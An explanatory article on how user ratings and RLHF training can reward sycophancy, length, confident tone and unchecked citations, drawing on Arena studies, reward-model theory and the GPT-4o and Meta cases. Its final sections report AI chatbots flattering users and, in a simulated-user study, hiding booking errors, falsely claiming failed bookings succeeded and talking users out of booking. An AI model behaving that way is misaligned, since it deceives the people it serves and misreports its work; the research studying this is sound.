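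Community Alignment may also be less reassuring about factual claims than about moral ones. Among its American annotators, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones. The 10.1-point figure is tentative because it comes from only 375 pairs, taken from about 125 choices.

Chatbot Arena comes closest to everyday ratings because its voters are users with their own questions and beliefs at stake, not crowdworkers acting as users. But it probably looks better than ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because its voters see two answers. A mistaken voter may see a correction next to an answer that confirms the mistake, while someone who sees only the confirming answer has nothing to compare it with.

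### How a fair preference can teach a bad habit

Users who are right have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them. But a reward model trained on their ratings could learn to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief and choose between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. 800 of them are right, and 60% of those choose the agreeing answer. The other 200 are wrong, and 45% of those choose it, so 570 users choose agreement overall. A reward model that can't distinguish the users who are right from those who are wrong will learn to score agreeing answers about 0.28 higher for everyone. It will favour agreement with mistaken users, even though 55% of the mistaken users in the data preferred to be corrected. Training a chatbot against this reward model can make it agree habitually, even though the bonus is small.

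A reward model could avoid the error by learning when users are wrong, but it would need facts that the ratings alone don't supply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about datasets with many valid claims. They didn't train a model on the preference data, so they showed that the risk exists but didn't measure its size. They recommend checking the agreement gap separately for different kinds of claim and user, and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

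### Whether the research measures human reactions

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy has largely left people out. They identify five common ways of measuring it:

- giving the model a description of the user and seeing whether its answers shift to match;
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer;
- putting misleading words in the question;
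- pairing an image with a false statement about it;
- having another language model judge the answers.

None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive a model's tendency to agree with them. A model that abandons a correct answer when challenged may be trying to please, in the loose sense researchers give the phrase, or it may be easily confused. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured human reactions.

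The objection is a good reason not to use benchmark scores as evidence about ratings. For example, 11 models endorsed users' actions more often than people did, but that doesn't show that users reward models for doing so. After the review appeared, however, Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain published experiments that measured people's reactions directly.

The objection still applies in part to the analyses of preference data by Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues. People made the choices in those datasets, but language models labeled which answers were agreeable, and nobody asked the voters why they chose them. Some may have preferred an agreeable answer because it was clearer or more detailed. The reason matters less to a company that trains on ratings than the pattern of choices, because a reward model can learn to favor agreeable answers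 whatever the voters' reasons were.

### Measuring the gap among users who are wrong

The overall agreement gap includes users who were right, so a designer who wants to know whether ratings reward sycophancy needs the gap among users who were wrong. The designer can calculate it from the checked sample if the checkers also record whether each user stated a belief and whether that belief was correct.

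With side-by-side votes, the designer can repeat Bhattacharjee and colleagues' calculation using only users with false beliefs. With thumbs ratings, the designer can compare approval of answers that went along with the false belief and answers that corrected it. If 88% of mistaken users liked answers that went along and 70% liked corrections, the gap is 18 points in favour of going along. A negative gap would mean that users reward being corrected. If about half the side-by-side votes are between equally agreeable answers, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about ±7 points, which is enough to detect a gap as large as Chatbot Arena's on invalid moral claims. Measuring a gap to within 2 points would take about 4,800 pairs.

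Existing logs may not contain enough corrections, especially if the chatbot is already sycophantic. Those they do contain may mostly concern obvious errors, which users accept more readily. A small experiment avoids both problems. The company can show mistaken users one answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them, matched for length, tone and amount of explanation, and tell them afterwards which was right. It should report the results separately for factual and moral claims, and for defensive and receptive users.

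## Do users reward confidence, length and citations?

Many questions, such as when Swiss women got the vote, contain no opinion for a chatbot to agree with. The user has to judge the reply by what she can see, like a firm tone, historical detail, a tidy list or links. Using these cues is often reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more information and a link may lead to good evidence. But a model can add all of them to a wrong date as easily as to the right one.

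### Confident wording

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone, and another for a cautious and uncertain one. Some crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, while others rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and used their verdicts as the expert standard.

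Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more so in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may come across as assertive. The researchers also concede that their own verdicts, which served as the expert standard, weren't strictly unbiased. And the crowdworkers judged answers to questions they hadn't asked.

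*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied how people respond to confident wording. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look up the answer. All were bilingual and did half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the chatbot about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

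In a separate test on exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of questions. The researchers also note that people tend to rely on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", even more than on those with emphatic ones.

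Reliance and ratings can differ. Someone may rely on a mediocre answer because checking it is a nuisance, or give a thumbs-up to a hedged answer and then check it. The participants also never saw a full answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ratings. But a user who relies on an answer without checking it has little besides its wording and her prior knowledge to base a rating on.

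### Measuring the effect of length and layout

Researchers use *style control* to estimate how much an answer's appearance affects votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, explained the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). Like the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, it includes features of the two answers in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it also gives each model its own score.

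For each vote, the researchers count the length of both answers in tokens (words or parts of words) and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, $(a-b)/(a+b)$. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. They then standardise the differences so that the features are comparable, and fit this formula to the votes:

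$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the models that wrote the two answers, $z_k$ is the standardised difference in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates the scores and effects together, and it can separate them because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from question to question. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the estimated effect of length goes up. Ranking the models by $\beta$ alone estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and layout.

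The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, giving one of them answers that are one standard deviation longer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.20 in the formula, and length accounts for 0.25. With answers of equal length, A would therefore trail by 0.05 and would be expected to win about 49% of votes.

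Such adjustments moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place in the ranking, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

LMArena later added emoji and tone to the regression (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emoji had almost no effect. Much of the raw advantage may therefore come from other features of cheerful answers, or from the models that tend to write them. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking. Meta had customised it to optimise for human preference, according to an Arena statement reproduced in Willison (2025).

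### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should be a better guide to accuracy than length, because readers can check the sources. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Search Arena* whether voters distinguish good citations from bad ones. They collected about 12,000 public votes on answers from chatbots, nearly all of which could search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

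Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. All else equal, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in either kind has about a 57% chance of winning. Voters seem to have noticed the links without checking what they led to. Checking might not always have helped, since some irrelevant pages were on related topics and some claims differed only subtly from their source. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, so part of the effect may be a preference for length.

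Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *SciArena*, where researchers voted on answers about scientific literature. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training.

| Coefficient | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
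| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |

SciArena's voters rewarded citations that supported a claim and penalised those that didn't. The last two rows aren't fully comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, and the contradicting ones may account for much of the penalty.

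Expertise could explain the contrast, but the sites also differ in other ways. People who ask about scientific literature usually want sources, whereas only about a fifth of the requests on Search Arena were simple factual lookups. SciArena also removed formatting from the answers and gave both models the same papers. The type of question seems to matter for length in particular. On factual lookups, Search Arena's length coefficient was 0.156, close to SciArena's, even though its voters were members of the public. No study has varied expertise, task and training separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

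A second analysis of SciArena's votes complicates the result for citation counts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and zero when it cites the same source every time. They also accounted for length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity then raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length had no reliable effect. The researchers who voted may have valued additional sources but disliked repeated references to the same ones.

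Hou and colleagues found the same pattern for citations in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by PhD-level annotators. These annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. But a one-standard-deviation lead in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 points, so expertise doesn't reliably remove the preference for length. However, every comparison was between the same two models, so length is hard to separate from other differences between them.

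The paper argues that many projects don't tell annotators clearly enough how to judge answers. It recommends explicit guidance on citations and tools that show the relevant passage from each source. A company can't expect its users to do research, but it could show them the passage behind each link before asking for a rating.

### What people say they value

Asking users what they care about does not avoid these biases. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants first scored how important several qualities were to them in an AI's answers. The participants then rated answers from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt. On average, participants scored the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 89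 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 90.

Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, comparing answers to the same prompt and accounting for which model wrote each one. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI subtracted 2.1.

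Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. This suggests users may tolerate ordinary caveats, even if they dislike answers that sound unsure throughout. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were an extreme case, because the researchers instructed the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic.

The researchers then tested whether people who considered a quality more important also gave it more weight in their ratings. They found no clear sign of this when they measured the qualities by features of the text, such as using the density of numbers and names to measure factual content. But people did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on the qualities those people valued.

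People may sincerely say they value factual answers and still reward answers that only seem factual. In one study, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that perception. The longer answers may have been more informative, since the median answer was only 57 words long, but the study didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

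More specific feedback was a better predictor of ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A company can therefore learn something about a user's taste for length from her comments about it, but her statement that she values accuracy doesn't show whether she can recognise it.

### The limits of style control

Style control doesn't solve the problem in the Swiss example. Suppose two answers have the same length, layout and number of links, but one gives the date as 1959 and the other as 1971. The method has no style difference to adjust for. If voters prefer the wrong date because it comes with a plausible story about a referendum, the adjusted scores will still reflect that preference.

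The method can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Corrections pose a similar problem because explaining them well takes more words. If longer answers win partly because they are more accurate, the regression may attribute some of the benefit of accuracy to length. A model that wins votes by explaining carefully would then rank too low.

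Adding more features to the regression doesn't necessarily help, because each coefficient depends on which other features are included. In SciArena's votes, the effect of citation count was slightly positive in one analysis and negative in the other. Effects can also differ between tasks. On Search Arena, length had about twice as much effect overall as on factual lookups, so a single adjustment for all questions would overcorrect for length on the lookups.

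An experiment would give clearer evidence than a regression on existing votes. A company could write the same facts at two lengths, check that the substance hasn't changed, and show each version to randomly chosen users. The same approach would work for tone, or for adding irrelevant links to an answer.

None of this measures accuracy, which has to be checked separately. In July 2026, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). A company that has fact-checked the answers in a sample of side-by-side votes can also add correctness to the regression as another feature. Its coefficient would show how much being right helps an answer when length, layout and citations are equal. Suppose the coefficient is 0.10 for a right answer against a wrong one, and 0.25 for each standard deviation of length. If the two models are otherwise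 evenly matched, a wrong answer one standard deviation longer would beat the right one about 54% of the time.

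## How training enlarges a small bias in ratings

Raters' preference for agreement is usually modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures imply that Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. A chatbot trained on such votes can come to favor agreement much more strongly than the voters did. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens and how large the effect can be.

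### How training changes the odds

For a question $x$, RLHF maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes drift cheaper. The best possible solution is

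$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$, the average weight under the base model, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on votes without a separate reward model, aims at the same solution. Many papers, including *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), use $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, so $\beta = 0.1$ in those papers corresponds to $\beta = 10$ here.

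Suppose a user says she believes Swiss women got the vote in 1959. The base model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction, which is the gap it would learn if 62% of voters preferred agreement. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 30 to 70, by $e^{0.5\beta}$.

| Optimisation pressure ($\beta$) | Odds multiplied by | Rate of agreement |
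|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

The voters' preference is 62 to 38 in every row. If the base model had agreed half the time, training at $\beta = 1$ would have reproduced the voters' split exactly, and training at $\beta = 4$ would have raised agreement to 88%. High values of $\beta$ are not unusual. The DPO experiments in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) used settings equivalent to $\beta$ values of about 3 and 10. But real training only approximates the ideal solution, so a real model may change much less than the table suggests.

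### Which behaviours grow

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of the behaviour by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that among the base model's own answers, those that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than those that don't.

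Training can make a model agree with users more often even if raters don't favor agreement itself. If agreeing answers tend to sound more confident, and raters reward confidence, training will make agreement more common. A preference for length could have the opposite effect and reduce sycophancy, because well-explained corrections tend to be long.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average weight of agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average weight of corrections. In the Swiss example at $\beta = 1$, with the score of corrections set to zero, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136. Dividing by $Z = 1.19$ gives the rise of 11 percentage points in the table.

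The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why the effect nearly vanishes when the base model almost never agrees with a false belief. If the base model agreed in one answer in 1,000, training at $\beta = 4$ would raise the rate to only 0.7%, because there would be so few agreeing answers to favour. Consistently correct answers from the base model therefore give some protection, and the danger is greatest on questions where its answers are mixed. At $\beta = 14$, however, even a starting rate of one in 1,000 would rise above 50%.

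### When average scores mislead

Light training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Under heavier training, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that 1% of corrections are excellent and score 2, while the rest score 0 and agreeing answers still score 0.5. Agreement has a much higher average score, and training at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 40%. But at $\beta = 4$, that share falls to 9%, because each excellent correction has about 400 times the weight of an agreeing answer. The opposite can also happen if a reward model scores corrections higher on average but gives its highest scores to a few persuasive answers that confirm the user's mistake. A developer who compares only average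 scores would then expect sycophancy to fall, but heavy training would increase it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty for drift can also fail. If very large reward errors are common enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured didn't appear to have such errors.

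Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by keeping the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts (*best-of-N selection*). Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, replacing the exponential weight with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. In the Swiss example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the chatbot corrects the user only if all $N$ drafts are corrections. It agrees 76% of the time with four drafts and 99.7% with 16. Because only the ranking of the answers matters, a gap of 0.01 between the two scores would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5. In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so a small gap has less effect than a large one.

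### When votes produce a reward for agreement

The calculations so far take the reward model as given. Shapira and colleagues also ask which patterns of voting would lead it to favour agreement. Only votes between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correction $y_0$ bear directly on this. For each such pair, take the log-odds that a voter prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs as the base model would produce them:

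$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the votes correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, $B$ equals the gap in average reward. If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time in every pair, the gap is about 0.49, which matches the example's 0.5 up to rounding.

$B$ measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. Collecting questions from both sides therefore won't remove the bias.

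A majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee a positive $B$ either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and win 60% of votes against any correction. The remaining one in ten are so obviously wrong that 99% of voters prefer the correction. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but the few answers that lose by a wide margin bring $B$ down to −0.09. Very light training would then make agreement slightly less common.

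Heavier training would still make agreement more common. With the same votes and a base rate of 30%, agreement would rise to 37% at $\beta = 1$ and 66% at $\beta = 4$, because training would discard the obviously wrong answers and keep the plausible ones. $B$ is therefore reliable as a guide only when optimisation pressure is low.

Real votes never fit the formula perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's average error in predicting votes. If all the actual and predicted vote shares lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the guarantee requires $B$ to exceed 0.22. With an average error of 5 points, $B$ must exceed 0.56, so a 62% preference would no longer be enough. A real reward model may also exaggerate a bias in its data. *Flattery, Fluff, and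 Fog* (2025) concludes that standard training methods magnify subtle flaws in preference data.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as users do, because they may prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. They didn't test this.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are with factual questions in which a simulated user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences. For roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the answers that supported the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward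 models of very different sizes.

The reward models therefore scored the correction higher on most questions, but scored agreement with the user's mistake higher on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain because the instruction to support the user may also have produced a more encouraging style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Not every question had a factual answer, either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

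The researchers then tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. They divided the questions by whether the reward model gave agreeing answers a higher average score. A different model drafted $N$ new answers to each question, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection). As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, this confirms the second half of the argument, from reward to behaviour, but doesn't show that biased raters caused the gaps.

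The three reward models were small and old. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer ones, using only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the newer models scored that answer highest 24 to 58% of the time, compared with 63% for an older model.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than rater bias. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found high rates of sycophancy in base models, before any preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on pairs of answers can increase sycophancy even when the data are neutral.

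### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is only one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

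$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the Swiss example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every $\beta$. The penalty cancels the gap in reward, so the rate of agreement stays at 30%. If training would have reduced agreement without the penalty, the penalty is zero. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing answers and corrections, but it leaves the relative probabilities within each group as RLHF set them. For example, if raters prefer clear corrections to muddled ones, the model still learns to write clear ones.

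Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all questions with false beliefs. This penalty keeps the average rate of sycophancy from rising, although the rate may still rise on some questions.

The penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, and ratings don't supply that information. A developer who had it could reward correct answers directly. Without it, the developer would have to penalise all agreement, including agreement with users who are right. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement from the internal workings of their reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* cautions that training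 against sycophancy can make a model worse at changing its answer when it should.

The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, which can be implicit. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained a model to prefer answers that a language model had labelled neutral. When users described harmful things they had done or meant to do, the trained model took an explicit stance in 0.6% of its replies, down from 15.7% before training. But when a user described cheating on a girlfriend, it said the user's feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating. A detector that looks for explicit endorsement would miss such replies, and training against that detector would encourage more of them.

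Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but an earlier experiment tested a cruder version. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used the reward to select the best of up to 32 drafts. As the number of drafts increased, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward, but less closely with the penalty. This shows that a penalty can reduce sycophancy, but not whether it improves accuracy, because feedback on poems has no correct answer.

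Even a perfect detector would only stop sycophancy from rising. In the Swiss example, the model would still confirm the wrong date 30% of the time, as it did before training. Its corrections could also be wrong, since the penalty is the same for an answer of 1965 as for one of 1971. If the user asks for the date without suggesting one, the penalty doesn't apply, so a confident answer of 1959 keeps whatever reward the raters' votes gave it.

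## What happened when models were trained on ratings

The cleanest test of user ratings would be to train two copies of a model, one with ratings and one without, and compare the accuracy of their answers. None of the five cases below is exactly that test. OpenAI and Meta used thumbs ratings from real users, but neither reported how the ratings affected accuracy. The three research studies have better controls, but their raters are simulated, hurried or not human.

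### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

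OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted mix of reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

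OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The update also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and each "may have played a part". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before training, and agreement scores 0.3 below correction on the main reward. By the formula in the previous section, training at $\beta = 10$ reduces the rate of agreement to 2%. If a thumbs reward adds 0.2 in favour of agreement, the rate after training is 14%. If another change weakens the main penalty by 0.15 instead, the rate is 9%. With both changes, agreement scores 0.05 above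 correction, and the rate rises to 41%.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side votes, so the test was hardly independent of the thumbs-up ratings the model was trained to earn.

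Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results despite their unease and released the update. It now calls that the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results are good.

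This is the most realistic of the five cases, since the users, the ratings and the product were all real. But OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. It also didn't report whether the new version made more factual errors. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, so feedback may have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

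### Why Meta kept thumbs-up out of the reward

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more deliberate experiment, in which Meta's engineers developed 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was to increase engagement rather than truthfulness. Engagement meant how regularly people used the chatbot ("breadth") and how much they used it when they did ("depth").

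The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The engineers also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But the engineers judged it unsuitable as a direct reward, because a chatbot could raise its score without improving its replies much.

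One problem was that users often didn't rate clarifying questions but did rate the concrete answers that came later, so the predictor favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Suppose someone asks when Swiss women got the vote, without saying whether she means national or local elections. Training a chatbot on the predicted thumbs-up would encourage it to pick one meaning and answer at length instead of asking which she meant.

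Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to reward such pleasantries. The engineers compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The predictor also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. It could also take the shortcut described earlier, basing its predictions on the type of conversation (such as romantic role-play or image generation) instead of the quality of the reply.

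The failure of version 12 gave the engineers a second reason for caution. Before each release, they used reward models to compare the new version's replies with the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors. In the A/B test that followed, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

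Meta's engineers concluded that they had trained version 12 too hard against the reward model, pushing the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat a rate above 65% as a warning. The failure doesn't show that thumbs ratings in particular were to blame, because annotators' rankings were the main reward.

Meta kept a limited use for thumbs-up ratings. Its engineers choose examples for the next version of the chatbot to imitate by best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several drafts. A model that predicts thumbs-up ratings contributes to the score, as does one that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation. The thumbs-up predictor can affect which of a few existing drafts the chatbot imitates, but the chatbot isn't trained for thousands of steps to maximize that predictor's score.

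Some bad habits had causes other than the reward. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The chatbot still went from an average of 0.2 emoji per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So if a model becomes more flattering during training, its developers can't assume that the reward is the cause.

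The paper contains little about accuracy. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was built on. It scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model. Large-scale user ratings can't explain these drops, because version 7 was the last version before the public launch. But the drops do show that a chatbot can become more engaging while getting worse at answering questions correctly.

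### What simulated users taught a booking assistant

Before either company published its account, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot could learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the worst case. Language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the chatbot, a small Llama 3 model, on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

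In one test, simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to avoid mentioning it. Sometimes the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded. Other times it suggested they might not want to travel after all, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

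The users rewarded dishonesty unintentionally, because they liked hearing that they had a ticket and couldn't know that they didn't. A real traveller would eventually find out, so a rating given later might have taught the chatbot to be honest instead.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned a subtler way to avoid negative feedback, which was to talk users out of booking.

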